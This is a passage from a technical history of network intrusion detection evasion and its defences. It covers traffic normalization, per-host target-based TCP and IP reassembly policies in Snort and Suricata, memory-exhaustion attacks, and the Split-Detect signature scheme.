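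The normalizer removes ambiguities from incoming traffic before the monitor reads it, but outgoing traffic reaches the monitor first. An internal host that attacks someone outside can still exploit ambiguities in that traffic. A site concerned about this would need a second normalizer on the other side of the monitor, or a single device that both normalizes and monitors traffic.

### Connections that are already open

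When a normalizer starts or restarts, it has missed the handshakes of connections that are already open, just as a monitor would. Handley and colleagues called this the cold-start problem. Restarts are routine, because administrators have to change settings and recover leaked memory. An attacker can hold a connection open until a restart happens, or cause one by exploiting a suitable bug.

The scrubber accepted only connections that began with a handshake, so a restart cut off all the others. The opposite policy, creating a record for every unfamiliar packet, would let an attacker fill the memory with packets from connections that do not exist. The normalizer needs to tell the real connections from the false ones without storing anything. To do this, norm asks the host, on the assumption that the site's own hosts are trustworthy:

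1. If an unfamiliar packet comes from inside the site, norm creates a record of the connection.
2. If it comes from outside, norm removes the data, lowers the sequence number by one, forwards the packet and keeps no record of it. The result is a "keep-alive", a message that TCP hosts use to check whether a connection is still open.
3. If the connection exists, the internal host replies with an acknowledgment. This reply comes from inside, so norm now creates a record.
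4. If the connection does not exist, the host sends a reset or nothing at all, and norm has used no memory.

The sender's data does not arrive the first time, but TCP resends it.

Ptacek and Newsham had shown that a monitor cannot determine whether a host accepted a reset, and the same probe solves this problem. When norm forwards a reset from A to B, it then immediately sends B a keep-alive. If B has closed the connection, it replies with its own reset, and norm deletes its record of the connection. If B's end is still open, it replies with an acknowledgment, and norm keeps the record. Norm also keeps the record if the probe or the reply is lost, which wastes a little memory but does not let an attack through.

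Window scaling leaves part of the cold-start problem without a clean solution. The header field for a host's window has 16 bits, which limits the window to about 64 kilobytes. To use larger windows, the two hosts agree on a scaling factor during the handshake. With a factor of 8, a field value of 10,000 means 80,000 bytes. A normalizer that missed the handshake doesn't know the factor, and Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it. The normalizer therefore cannot tell which data the host will reject as beyond the limit. To avoid the ambiguity, it must either save its records somewhere that survives a restart or prevent all hosts from using scaling. Preventing scaling slows down fast long-distance connections, so a site with many of these might prefer to accept the ambiguity.

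### Attacks on the normalizer's memory

An attacker can send many fragments that never complete a packet. Handley and colleagues limited the memory for fragments and discarded the oldest when it filled up. The fragments of a genuine packet tend to arrive close together, so an attacker must send a great many fragments to push them out. An occasional loss is acceptable because IP doesn't guarantee delivery.

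Floods of TCP packets are harder to resist. An attacker can send many connection requests, or packets that seem to belong to unknown connections. She can also open a real connection and send a lot of data without waiting for replies, and the normalizer must store all of it in case a retransmission conflicts with it. Handley and colleagues had the normalizer monitor its memory use and, when memory runs low, create new TCP records only in response to packets from internal hosts. This limits the attacker to connections that those hosts have answered. The normalizer can also drop connections that are making no progress.

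If a normalizer runs out of memory anyway, it can fail closed, as a firewall does. But an attacker might then exhaust its memory on purpose to cut off a site's legitimate connections, and Handley and colleagues said designers must assess this risk. Overloading the processor is less useful to an attacker, since it delays packets without letting an ambiguous one through.

### How fast norm ran

Handley and colleagues tested norm on a 1.1 GHz AMD Athlon PC running FreeBSD 4.2, which they said cost less than $1,000. Their main trace recorded 100,000 packets from the internet link of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. TCP made up 88 percent of it, and the average packet was 491 bytes. They loaded the trace into memory, then timed only the next step, in which norm processed it and wrote the results to another part of memory.

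They ran the same test on two artificial traces. One was the recording with its TCP headers replaced by UDP headers, which norm can check without storing anything. The other consisted of 92-byte UDP packets. In another test, they duplicated every TCP packet in the recording so that norm had to compare each copy with the original. The table gives packets per second.

| Trace | Copying only | All checks on |
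|---|---|---|
| Laboratory recording | 727,270 | 101,000 |
| Same recording with UDP headers | 727,270 | 378,000 |
| 92-byte UDP packets | 1,015,600 | 626,400 |
| Laboratory recording with TCP packets duplicated | not reported | 60,220 |

On the recording, norm processed 397 megabits per second, or 101,000 packets per second. That is about twice what a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction needs. With every TCP packet duplicated, norm still processed 236 megabits per second.

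These figures leave out the work of receiving packets from the network and sending them on. That work is slow for an ordinary program, which is how the tested version of norm ran, but Handley and colleagues expected a production version to run inside the operating system's kernel. They pointed out that the Click software router, running in Linux on a slower processor, could forward 333,000 small packets per second. They could reasonably conclude that a kernel version could keep up with their link, but they had not built one. They also claimed that it could withstand a flood of small packets. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested small packets only with UDP, and each TCP packet takes norm more work.

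Heavy fragmentation slowed norm the most. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich cut the recording into about three million fragments averaging 35.7 bytes and shuffled them to different degrees. With little shuffling, norm processed about 90 megabits of fragments per second. Shuffling across intervals of 2,000 packets reduced this to 41 megabits per second, below the speed of the link. They accepted that norm would have to drop some fragments in an attack that severe.

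### Checking retransmissions with less memory

Storing all unacknowledged data takes more memory on faster links. A normalizer can save memory by storing a hash of each segment instead, which is a short number computed from the segment's contents. When a retransmission arrives, the normalizer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. If the contents differ, the hashes almost certainly differ too.

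This works only if the retransmission covers the same bytes as the original. Suppose A sends "TACK" as bytes 103–106 in one segment and later resends only "CK" as bytes 105–106. The normalizer has one hash for all four bytes and cannot use it to check two of them. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson found in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization* (2008) that 20 to 30 percent of retransmissions in their traces did not cover the same byte ranges as the original segments. TCP lets senders divide data differently when they resend it, so a normalizer cannot simply treat these retransmissions as attacks.

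Vutukuru and colleagues designed RoboNorm, a normalizer that stores only hashes of the data. They reported that it can still detect every inconsistent retransmission, that it needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory of a normalizer that stores the data itself, and that it resists attempts to exhaust its resources. The normalizer of 2001 could replace a conflicting copy with the original. RoboNorm cannot recover the original from a hash, so it can only detect the conflict and block the copy.

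### Does normalizing break honest traffic?

In the speed test on the laboratory recording, norm made 112,308 changes to 100,000 packets. Only 757 were to TCP. Most of the rest were routine, such as raising the time-to-live or clearing the Don't Fragment flag. Handley and colleagues described the recording as nothing unusual, so these were mostly changes to legitimate traffic. The count is somewhat higher than a site should expect, because the test applied every check in both directions, and a site would normally apply fewer to outgoing packets.

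Most of these changes would go unnoticed, but some have drawbacks. Senders set the Don't Fragment flag to find out how large a packet the path can carry. If the normalizer clears it, routers fragment the large packets instead, which can slow a connection and increase losses. Handley and colleagues thought this would not be a serious problem on many networks.

In their general reply to the objection, they separated packets that break the protocol's rules from those that are legal but ambiguous, such as packets with a low time-to-live. Correcting or dropping the first kind takes nothing from anyone who follows the rules, but changing the second removes a legitimate function. For ambiguous packets, more protection interferes more with what the two ends intended, uses more memory and lowers speed. They made most normalizations optional instead of seeking a single best balance, so that each site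 could choose according to its users, its need for speed and the attacks it expected. They also warned that people tend to undervalue the protocols' original meaning and may sacrifice it for short-term convenience.

This is a good answer when the site that gains the protection also suffers the side effects. An administrator can judge whether the protection is worth losing incoming traceroute. But Handley and colleagues reasoned about these effects one header field at a time and did not measure how often real connections were disrupted. Local choice also doesn't help the designer of a new protocol, which has to work under every site's settings.

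Ten years later Handley, Honda, Nishida and colleagues raised this problem in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* They wrote that the internet had "ossified" through efforts to improve security and speed up existing applications. They listed traffic normalizers, firewalls and other devices as responsible, but the list does not show how much of the damage normalizers did.

Handley also helped write the standard for Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths at once. *TCP Extensions for Multipath Operation with Multiple Addresses*, by Ford, Raiciu and colleagues, required that the protocol not rely on segments arriving unmodified, because devices on the way may split or merge them and may remove TCP options. Multipath TCP sends all its control information in a TCP option, and the last TCP rule in norm's list of normalizations removes any option that norm does not otherwise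 handle. At a site that applied this rule, Multipath TCP would fall back to ordinary TCP, so the connection would still work but without the extra paths.

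## 2003 to 2007: matching each host's own reassembly rules

A normalizer changes packets so that every host interprets them the same way, but the changes can interfere with legitimate connections. Target-based reassembly instead leaves the traffic alone. It requires learning how each protected host resolves conflicts, so that the monitor can resolve them the same way. Handley and colleagues had doubts about this approach in 2001 because the monitor would need a model of every operating system on the site. For overlapping data, though, the model can be small, since the monitor mainly needs the rule each host uses to choose between two copies.

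### The same segments, two readings

Suppose A sends B "ATTACK" as bytes 102 to 107, and sends byte 101, a space, last. TCP delivers bytes in order, so B has to store the later bytes until byte 101 arrives.

1. A sends "AT00" as bytes 102–105.
2. A sends "TACK" as bytes 104–107.
3. A sends the space as byte 101, and B passes the whole text to its application.

The two segments conflict at bytes 104 and 105.

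| Byte | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older segment | A | T | 0 | 0 | | |
| Newer segment | | | T | A | C | K |
| Result if the host keeps older data | A | T | 0 | 0 | C | K |
| Result if the host keeps newer data | A | T | T | A | C | K |

If B keeps the newer data and the monitor keeps the older, B's application receives "ATTACK" while the monitor searches "AT00CK" and finds nothing, which is called evasion. If B keeps the older data and the monitor keeps the newer, the monitor raises an alert for a string that B never received, which is called insertion. An attacker can use insertion to waste analysts' time with false alarms, or to feed the monitor data that triggers a bug in it.

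Aubard and colleagues, who use these two strings, noticed that the original 1998 definitions do not cover this case. Ptacek and Newsham treated each chunk as wholly accepted or wholly dropped, but dropping either segment here would leave a gap, so neither six-letter text could result. Aubard and colleagues therefore defined the attacks by whether the malicious data appears only in the host's version or only in the monitor's. They also noted that the attacker must make the harmless version a valid message in the application's protocol, or it may cause errors or alerts of its own.

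A setting for "older" or "newer" is still not enough to describe real hosts. Some of them choose by position, so the result can depend on which segment A sends first:

| Host's rule | "AT00" arrives first | "TACK" arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the older data | AT00CK | ATTACK |
| Keep the newer data | ATTACK | AT00CK |
| Keep data from the segment that starts earlier in the stream | AT00CK | AT00CK |
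| Keep data from the segment that starts later in the stream | ATTACK | ATTACK |

For these two arrangements, Windows follows the first rule in the table, FreeBSD the third and Solaris the fourth. Aubard and colleagues found that all three have kept their TCP rules since 2007. Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies*, part of the manual for the company's intrusion detection products, lists three criteria that hosts use when reassembling fragments: the order of arrival, the offset, and where a fragment begins and ends relative to those it overlaps. Operating systems all use these criteria but weigh them differently.

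### Why hosts differ

The standards for TCP and for IPv4, the version of IP described so far, neither forbid overlaps nor require a host to keep a particular copy. In 2003 a programmer named Murali asked about overlaps on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standards, in a thread called *overlapping TCP segments during reassembly*. Murali had found that the BSD code trims an incoming segment where it overlaps a stored one that starts earlier in the stream, but trims the stored segment if it starts later, and wanted to know why.

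The reply was that an overlap indicates a retransmission, which can correct a transmission error but cannot change the data, so all valid copies of a byte must have the same value. On this assumption it doesn't matter which copy a host keeps, and programmers could choose whichever suited their code. An attacker who sends conflicting copies violates the assumption, so the monitor has to keep the same copy as the host.

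### Active Mapping

Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson presented a way to collect these rules automatically at an IEEE security symposium in May 2003. They called it Active Mapping. A mapping program sends test packets to each host on the site and stores the results in a profile, which the monitor looks up when it reassembles traffic for that host. The profile has two parts:

- Network path: the number of routers between the monitor and the host, and the largest packet that can reach it.
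- Host behaviour: which data the host keeps when fragments or segments overlap, and which reset messages it accepts.

The path measurements counter the time-to-live attack on "ATTACK" without changing a packet. A monitor with B's profile can work out that the false "X" will expire before it reaches B, so it ignores "X" and reads "ATTACK" as B does.

To find a host's rule for fragments, Shankar and Paxson sent six fragments that overlap in three places. Each fragment carried its own number, repeated, so the reassembled packet showed which fragment had supplied each part. Counting in units of eight bytes, fragment 1 filled positions 1–3, fragment 2 filled 5–6, fragment 3 filled 7–9, fragment 4 filled 2–5, fragment 5 filled 7–9 again, and fragment 6 filled 10–12. Five rules give five different results:

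| Rule | How it resolves an overlap | Reassembled packet |
|---|---|---|
| First | keep the older data | 111422333666 |
| Last | keep the newer data | 144442555666 |
| BSD | keep the fragment that starts earlier, or the older if they start together | 111442333666 |
| BSD-right | keep the fragment that starts later, or the newer if they start together | 144422555666 |
| Linux | keep the fragment that starts earlier, or the newer if they start together | 111442555666 |

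Fragments 2 and 4 conflict at position 5. Fragment 2 arrived first but starts at position 5, while fragment 4 starts at position 2. A host with the First rule keeps the data from fragment 2. A BSD host keeps the data from fragment 4 because that fragment starts earlier. Postel's 1981 example procedure uses the Last rule.

An analyst who investigates an attack afterwards has the same problem as the monitor. The SANS Internet Storm Center generated this pattern of fragments and opened it in Wireshark, a program for examining captured packets, which displayed the BSD result. An analyst relying on Wireshark would find attacks aimed at BSD hosts and miss those aimed at hosts with other rules.

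Shankar and Paxson modified a NIDS to use the profiles and reported that this added very little runtime overhead. The mapping program does most of the work in advance by probing the hosts, whereas a normalizer must store and compare data for every connection as it happens. Shankar and Paxson also mapped about 6,700 hosts and found that they varied widely in how they handled ambiguous packets, so the differences were not limited to a few rare systems.

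Their method covers only behaviour that stays the same between the probe and the attack, so it cannot predict when a host will drop a packet for lack of memory, one of the problems Ptacek and Newsham had raised. The overlap tests were also incomplete. The newer of two overlapping chunks can start before, at or after the start of the older one, and end before, at or after its end, which makes nine arrangements. By Aubard and colleagues' count, the 2003 fragment test included three of them and the TCP test two.

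### Novak and Sturges

Judy Novak and Steven Sturges tested all nine. They worked with Martin Roesch, who wrote the widely used NIDS Snort, and were co-inventors with him on patents that belonged to Sourcefire, the company behind Snort. One of these patents, *Device, system and method for analysis of fragments in a fragment train* (Roesch, Novak and Sturges, 2011), cites the April 2005 revision of Novak's study of fragments and Novak and Sturges's study of TCP segments, dated 3 August 2007.

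They found the cases by hand, and Aubard and colleagues later confirmed that the list was complete. The tests had to overcome two difficulties.

The first was the checksum, which the tester has to calculate before sending, without knowing which copies the host will keep. If the reassembled data does not match the checksum, the host discards it and the tester learns nothing. Novak solved this by filling every eight-byte block with the same four pairs of letters in a different order, such as "AABBCCDD" and "DDCCBBAA". The checksum adds up the data two bytes at a time, so the order of the pairs does not affect the total. The checksum is therefore correct whichever blocks the host keeps, and the order of the pairs identifies each block.

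The other difficulty was that a host can pass a TCP segment to the application as soon as it arrives in sequence, so a conflicting copy comes too late to replace it. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the host's rule is to keep older data. Novak and Sturges therefore held back the data that comes just before the overlapping segments in the stream and sent it last, as A does with the space in the "ATTACK" example. For fragments, they held back the one that marks the end of the packet until last, since the host cannot finish reassembling without it.

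When Aubard and colleagues reused these methods, they sent the test data to an echo service, which returns whatever it receives. The reply shows directly which copies the host kept.

In the TCP study, Novak and Sturges tested each kind of overlap in its own sequence and also combined all of them in a longer "model" test. The fragment study used only the combined form. The two kinds of test would give the same results on a host that always followed a simple rule, but on some systems the results differ.

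Their results also led to rules that depend on more than which fragment starts earlier. According to the abstract by Roesch and colleagues, a policy can use the More Fragments bit as well as the offset, and can treat a fragment that completely covers another as a special case. None of the fragments that Shankar and Paxson sent in 2003 extended past another at both ends, so their test could not have revealed a rule for that case. A companion patent by Roesch, Novak and Sturges allows the same special case for TCP segments.

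### Per-host settings in Snort and Suricata

Snort first applied target-based reassembly to fragments, in a new component called Frag3. Roesch (2004) announced it in *Frag3 in CVS HEAD* and asked users to treat it as experimental. Frag3 also handled timeouts better than its predecessor and could raise eight kinds of alert for abnormal fragments.

The timeouts became important in February 2006, when someone published a way to evade Snort by exploiting a mismatch between its fragment timeout and the host's. mwatchinski (2006), writing from a Sourcefire address, replied that the company had rewritten the fragment code because of attacks like this. Administrators could set the overlap rule and the timeout separately for each address, and the reply included a configuration with the five-second timeout that the attack relied on.

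For TCP, Snort's *README.stream5* lists thirteen policies:

| Setting | Hosts it is meant for |
|---|---|
| first | any host that keeps the older data |
| last | any host that keeps the newer data |
| bsd | FreeBSD 4, NetBSD 2, OpenBSD 3 and newer versions; AIX |
| linux | Linux kernels 2.4 and 2.6 |
| old-linux | Linux kernels up to 2.2 |
| windows | Windows XP, 2000, NT and 98, plus versions without their own setting |
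| win2003 | Windows Server 2003 |
| vista | Windows Vista |
| solaris | Solaris 9 and newer |
| hpux10 | HP-UX 10 |
| hpux | HP-UX 11 and newer |
| irix | IRIX 6 and newer |
| macos | Mac OS 10.3 and newer |

An administrator assigns a policy to an address or a block of addresses and sets a default for all other hosts. In one example, Snort applies "windows" to one block, "linux" to another and "solaris" to all remaining hosts. When a segment arrives, Snort looks up the policy for its destination and reassembles the stream accordingly.

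The policies also cover timestamps, reset messages and data in SYN packets. Because no single setting for SYN data is right for a mixed network, the monitor can use each host's policy to accept such data for one destination and ignore it for another.

Suricata, a newer open-source NIDS, also lets administrators assign policies to addresses. Its early TCP reassembly code, by Singh and Julien, cites the 2007 study by Novak and Sturges as its reference. Both systems therefore inherited the same tests and any gaps in them.

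### Counting the policies

Sources give different numbers of policies, mostly because they count different things. The 2003 test has five rules for fragments. Snort lists thirteen policies for TCP, and Cisco's *Target-Based TCP Policies* repeats that number. Eleven of the thirteen are named after operating systems and two, "first" and "last", after the rule itself. Two systems can share an overlap rule and still need separate settings because they handle timestamps or resets differently, so there may be fewer than thirteen distinct overlap rules.

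Aubard and colleagues compared four families of operating systems across three protocols, so they refer to twelve policies, some of which are identical.

The number of distinct rules also depends on the test. In Aubard and colleagues' combined TCP test, Linux and FreeBSD made the same choice for all nine overlaps, so the four families followed three rules. When they tested each overlap separately, Linux kept the newer data in one case where FreeBSD kept the older, which gives four rules.

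In 2011 a Snort user noticed that the manual listed the fragment policy for Windows hosts as "first", while the configuration file supplied with Snort used a policy called "windows". The manual had treated two different policies as one. Joel (2011) explained on Snort's mailing list that the Windows policy usually favours the fragment that arrived first, with an exception that depends on the offset. Joel wrote that the definitions were in the research paper but had not been added to the product's documentation.

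### Zeek's single rule

Paxson's Bro, now called Zeek, applies one rule to all hosts instead of using per-host policies. Users can have it raise an alert when chunks overlap. For TCP it always keeps the older data, which matches Windows, but an attacker can arrange segments so that a FreeBSD or Solaris host keeps the newer data.

If a monitor applies a single reassembly rule to every host, administrators do not have to maintain a table of hosts, but alerts about conflicting data become essential. Aubard and colleagues argue that such a monitor should record the positions and contents of the conflicting data so an analyst can examine both versions. It also should not use the reassembled data for other purposes, such as extracting the certificates that identify websites, because it cannot determine which version the host received.

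Alerts on conflicting overlaps are useful only if such overlaps are rare in legitimate traffic. Ptacek and Newsham were more confident that they are rare than Handley and colleagues were. Aubard and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how often conflicting data occurs in real traffic, or of how much of it is harmless.

Snort and Suricata can raise such alerts too. Julien requested the feature for Suricata's TCP reassembly because resending different data is a way to avoid detection. An alert can warn the operator even when the monitor has the wrong rule for a host, so alerts are useful alongside per-host policies.

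### Keeping the host table correct

Per-host reassembly works only if the table is right, and this is difficult on large networks. Hin (2005), in *frag3 configuration*, asked Snort's users for advice about a class B network (about 65,000 addresses) with different operating systems "running everywhere". Hin found it almost impossible to match them all to policies.

The monitor on Hin's network was also in front of a firewall that performed address translation, which lets many machines share an outside address. Packets meant for several machines may reach a monitor placed there with only the firewall's address on them. If one machine runs Windows and another runs Linux, no single reassembly policy for that address is correct for both. Aubard and colleagues suggest choosing the policy for each connection instead of each address.

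Many networks also assign addresses temporarily and later give them to other machines, so a correct table entry can become wrong. An operating system update can also make an entry wrong if it changes how the host reassembles data. Developers then have to test the new version and add a policy for it, and administrators have to update their entries.

Administrators who don't set a policy for each host get the default. In the message *Frag3 target default setting* (Research, 2015), a user running Snort on a Linux web server pointed out that the supplied configuration applied the Windows fragment policy to every host. A site that keeps this setting uses one rule for all its hosts, as Zeek does, and in this case the rule was wrong for the Linux server.

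Passive fingerprinting tools guess a host's operating system from details of the packets it sends. Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits* describes a feature that automatically selects a fragment policy for each host from the information it has about the host's operating system. This is less direct than Active Mapping, which tests how the host treats an overlap, because it relies on someone having tested that version of the operating system. An attacker can use the same tools to identify the host's operating system and, if the administrator has configured the monitor correctly, work out the monitor's policy. The attacker can then look for an overlap that the policy handles incorrectly.

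### Forbidding overlaps

If every host handled overlaps the same way, the monitor would not need a table. The standards for IPv6, the successor to IPv4, now require this for fragments. When fragments overlap, the receiver must discard the whole packet instead of choosing between them. Aubard and colleagues date this rule to RFC 8200, the 2017 edition of the IPv6 standard, but an earlier amendment, RFC 5722, introduced it in 2009.

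Suppose an attacker splits a packet so that it can be reassembled to contain either "ATTACK" or "AT00CK". A host and a monitor that both follow the standard will discard the packet. The monitor needs no information about the host to reach the same result, and neither version of the message arrives.

The same ban would not work for TCP, because legitimate senders produce overlaps whenever they divide data differently on retransmission. A host could not always enforce a narrower ban on conflicting copies, because it usually deletes its stored copy once the application has read the data and then has nothing to compare a late retransmission with.

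For IPv4 and TCP, Aubard and colleagues recommend that operating systems adopt a common policy, such as always keeping the original data or always ignoring overlapping fragments. The ambiguity would disappear gradually as people replaced old systems, but until then monitors would still need policies for individual hosts. IPv6 monitors may need them too, because IPv6's ban on overlapping fragments removes the ambiguity only on hosts that obey it, and tests published from 2023 onward found that many do not.

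## 2005 to 2008: reassembly with limited memory

Even a monitor that has the right reassembly rule for every host must store incomplete data until the missing pieces arrive. An attacker can use up its memory by sending some pieces and never sending the rest. A 2005 design addresses this by limiting how much memory each sender can occupy, while a 2006 design reassembles only the connections that look suspicious.

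### Filling the memory

If A withholds byte 101 of a stream and sends B everything from byte 102 onward, the monitor has to store all of it, because byte 101 may still arrive. A can also send only the first fragment of each of thousands of packets. Ptacek and Newsham warned that a simple monitor would run out of memory this way. Dharmapurikar and Paxson report in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* that one such monitor, Paxson's Bro, stored out-of-order data until it ran out of memory and then failed.

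A monitor that searches for signatures cannot save memory by storing hashes instead of data, as Vutukuru and colleagues later did in RoboNorm, because it cannot search a hash for a signature. It therefore has to discard some data. Reclaiming memory too slowly only delays the attack's success, but reclaiming it too quickly loses data from real connections. Ptacek and Newsham added that an attacker need not wait for a timeout, because she can open so many meaningless connections that the monitor discards its record of the one that matters.

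Shortening the timeout for fragments saves memory, but an attacker can then wait until the monitor has discarded the first fragment and send the last one while the host still has the first.

A longer timeout than the host's is no safer. Take the packet whose first fragment carries "ATTA" and whose second carries "CK", and suppose the monitor waits 30 seconds and B waits 15:

1. At 0 seconds, A sends a false first fragment carrying "TAAT". The monitor and B both store it.
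2. At 15 seconds, B discards it.
3. At 20 seconds, A sends the second fragment, "CK". The monitor completes the packet and reads "TAATCK". B stores "CK" and waits for the first half.
4. At 21 seconds, A sends the true first fragment, "ATTA". B completes the packet and reads "ATTACK". The monitor treats the fragment as the start of another packet.

Verifying the checksum does not help the monitor, because the strings "TAAT" and "ATTA" in Novak's test data contain the same pairs of letters and so have the same checksum. The security company Symantec describes timeout attacks and attacks that overflow the memory a monitor uses for streams.

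### Gaps in ordinary traffic

Dharmapurikar and Paxson set out to design hardware that reassembles TCP streams at high speed even under attack. The device sits in the traffic path, so it can drop packets as well as inspect them. To find out how much memory it would need, they studied recorded packet headers from the internet links of five sites. They looked for gaps, which appear when a segment arrives with a higher sequence number than the next one expected. The device must store such a segment until the missing data arrives.

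| Recording | Connections | Share with a gap | Most memory needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, one subnet | 53,000 | 2% | 128 KB |
| Same university, sampled in 19 parts | 237,000 | 7% | 91 KB |
| Research laboratory, filtered | 50,000 | 9% | 68 KB |
| Same laboratory, all packets | 215,000 | 19% | 253 KB |
| Supercomputer center | 21,000 | 3% | 269 KB |
| Company with a congested link | 1.04 million | 17% | 202 KB |
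| University in Munich | 5.62 million | 13% | 560 KB |

Most gaps closed within a hundredth of a second. Resending a lost packet takes at least one round trip, which is usually longer than that, so most gaps probably arose because packets overtook one another. Between 85 and 97 percent of gaps had fewer than three packets waiting behind them, and nearly all needed less than 10 KB of memory.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson did not claim that the sites were representative. They recorded the first university in five-minute periods and excluded connections that were already open at the start or still open at the end, so long connections are under-represented. The Munich recording does not have this problem, and its results were mostly similar, although it needed more memory on average (178 KB, against less than 30 KB elsewhere). They also report that 0.1 to 0.5 percent of packets led to gaps, but the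 counts in their table give 1.6 percent for the company. The discrepancy does not affect the memory figures, which they measured separately.

### Limiting what each sender can occupy

The design allows each connection one gap at a time, which was enough for at least 95 percent of the connections that had gaps. If a segment would open a second gap, the device drops it and the sender transmits it again, which adds some delay.

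One gap can still take up a lot of memory, so the device also limits how much waiting data it holds for each connection. Dharmapurikar and Paxson used a limit of 25 KB in their calculations. An attacker could get around this by opening many connections, so they allowed each outside host only one connection with a gap. Honest hosts rarely needed more, since in every recording at most 0.5 percent of gaps overlapped in time with a gap on another connection from the same host. With this limit, an attacker who cannot complete TCP handshakes under forged addresses needs many machines to fill the memory.

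An attacker with enough machines can still fill the device's memory. The device then frees a randomly chosen block, because she could learn to protect her own data from a predictable rule. If most of the stored data is hers, most of the data lost will be too.

When a legitimate connection loses its stored data, the effect depends on how many packets were waiting. The device holds the first two out-of-order packets without forwarding them, so if it discards them, the sender retransmits them and the connection only slows down.

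When a third packet arrives, the device forwards all three and keeps copies, so that the host sends the three repeated acknowledgments that prompt the sender to replace a lost packet quickly. If the device then discards its copies, it must terminate the connection, because the host has uninspected data and an attacker could complete an attack by filling the gap. During an attack on its memory, the device therefore terminates only connections with three or more packets waiting.

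Dharmapurikar and Paxson calculated how many compromised machines, or "zombies", an attacker would need. In the equation for medium-sized attacks, C is the number of machines, r the rate at which each sends data, M the total memory and L the memory that legitimate connections are using. The number of legitimate blocks that the device discards per second is

e = r × C² × L / M²

The number of machines is squared because extra machines help the attacker in two ways. They fill the memory faster, and each machine can occupy less of it, so she loses less when the device terminates one of her connections. At most 15 percent of the discarded legitimate blocks belong to connections that the device must terminate.

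With 512 MB of memory and the 25 KB limit, an attacker needs at least about 20,000 machines to fill the memory. Dharmapurikar and Paxson wrote that terminating over 100 legitimate connections per second would take more than 100,000 machines, each sending 10 megabits per second. Their equation gives about 70,000 when L is 30 KB, so the published figure seems somewhat high. Even 70,000 machines would together send 700 gigabits per second, which would overwhelm the one-gigabit links at most of the sites they studied. These figures are calculations, and the paper reports no attack on a working device.

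Legitimate traffic in the recordings never needed more than 600 KB of memory, but the design uses hundreds of times as much. Dharmapurikar and Paxson noted that if they had relied on the recordings alone, they would have chosen a small, fast memory that an attacker could easily fill.

The design also depends on dropping packets, which a passive monitor cannot do. In *TCP normalization and reassembly decision*, Shuai asked Bro's developers why it had no normalizer. They replied that a normalizer would require Bro to run in the traffic path, which was not a priority for them.

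### Cutting the signature into pieces

Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, questioned whether a device needs to reassemble every connection. The paper covers intrusion prevention systems, which sit in the traffic path and drop packets that match a signature. Vendors advertised support for a million simultaneous connections. The records for that many connections, at least 128 bits each and probably ten times that in practice, would not fit on the processing chip.

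Their alternative, Split-Detect, cuts each signature into equal pieces and searches every packet for any of them. Suppose the device cuts a 24-byte signature into three pieces: bytes 1–8, 9–16 and 17–24. A sender can avoid detection only if no packet contains a whole piece, so she has to cut the signature inside all three.

The first cut falls inside the first piece, so the packet between the first two cuts starts at byte 2 or later. The second cut falls inside the second piece, so that packet ends at byte 15 or earlier and carries at most 14 bytes. By the same reasoning, the packet between the second and third cuts lies within bytes 10 to 23 and also carries at most 14 bytes. The two packets cannot both be that large, because together they cover at most the 22 bytes from 2 to 23.

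The packets at either end can be large because they can also carry data from before or after the signature. The two in the middle carry only signature bytes. To avoid sending a whole piece of p bytes, the sender must keep the packets in the middle to at most 2p − 2 bytes. She must therefore either send a whole piece, which the search will find, or send small packets, which the device can count.

Split-Detect counts a small packet as suspicious if it comes within one signature's length of the previous small packet, or if anything arrived out of order between them. The parts of a signature must end up next to each other in the stream, so the small packets that carry them will meet one of these conditions. An attacker could evade a simple count of consecutive small packets by inserting large filler packets with a time-to-live too low to reach the host.

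The device has a fast check for all traffic and a slower, full check for the connections it diverts:

1. The fast check searches each packet for every piece.
2. When a connection sends its first small packet, the fast check creates a short record with a count of 1. Connections that send no small packets need no record.
3. Each later small packet that meets one of the two conditions adds 1 to the count. The fast check also copies small packets to the full check, which may need them later.
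4. If a packet contains a piece, or the count reaches one less than the number of pieces, the fast check diverts the rest of the connection.
5. The full check reassembles the stream and blocks the connection if it finds the signature.

With three pieces, the count has to reach 2, so the second of the two middle packets diverts the connection. The fast check sends IP fragments and their connections straight to the full check. Fragments made up only a fraction of a percent of traffic.

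### The theorems and their assumptions

Varghese and colleagues proved two theorems about a connection whose packets a host could reassemble into the signature. Both hold even if packets arrive out of order or never reach the host. The first is that the fast check diverts the connection no later than the packet that would complete all the pieces of the signature except the first and last, and that by then the full check has copies of the earlier packets it needs. The second is that the full check drops that packet. The full check drops nothing from a connection that has no conflicting data and cannot produce those middle pieces in sequence.

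The proof requires hosts to reject conflicting data, because overlaps would otherwise break the counting argument. An attacker could send a series of large packets, each starting one byte later than the last and containing one correct byte followed by junk. If the host keeps the newer data, each packet corrects one more byte until the host reads "ATTACK", even though no packet is small or contains a piece of the signature.

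Varghese and colleagues therefore proposed that each host keep a copy of the last data it delivered to the application, up to the length of one segment. A new segment that adds data to the stream cannot reach back further than that, so the host can compare the overlap and reset the connection if the copies differ. They considered the change easy and expected that support from Windows and Linux would protect the most common targets. But Aubard and colleagues found that Windows, FreeBSD and Solaris still choose between conflicting copies.

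Another assumption is that operators will accept a near match, since the full check ignores the first and last pieces. Varghese and colleagues doubted that this would cause more false alarms if signatures were long, but admitted that security analysts would be hard to persuade. In the 24-byte example, the near match is only bytes 9–16, so eight matching bytes in harmless traffic could get a connection blocked. With ten pieces, the near match would cover 80 percent of the signature. Varghese and colleagues suggested sending the first and last few bytes of every packet to the full check so that it could confirm the whole signature.

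The third assumption is that the signature is an exact string, or a pattern of fixed length.

### How much work it saves

Varghese and colleagues simulated Split-Detect on recorded traffic. The table gives results for different ways of splitting a signature, using one recording from a fast internet link.

| Signature | Pieces | Largest "small" packet | Connections with a record | Packets sent to the full check |
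|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bytes | 3 of 16 bytes | 30 bytes | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| 30 bytes | 3 of 10 bytes | 18 bytes | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| 40 bytes | 4 of 10 bytes | 18 bytes | 6.8% | 10.9% |
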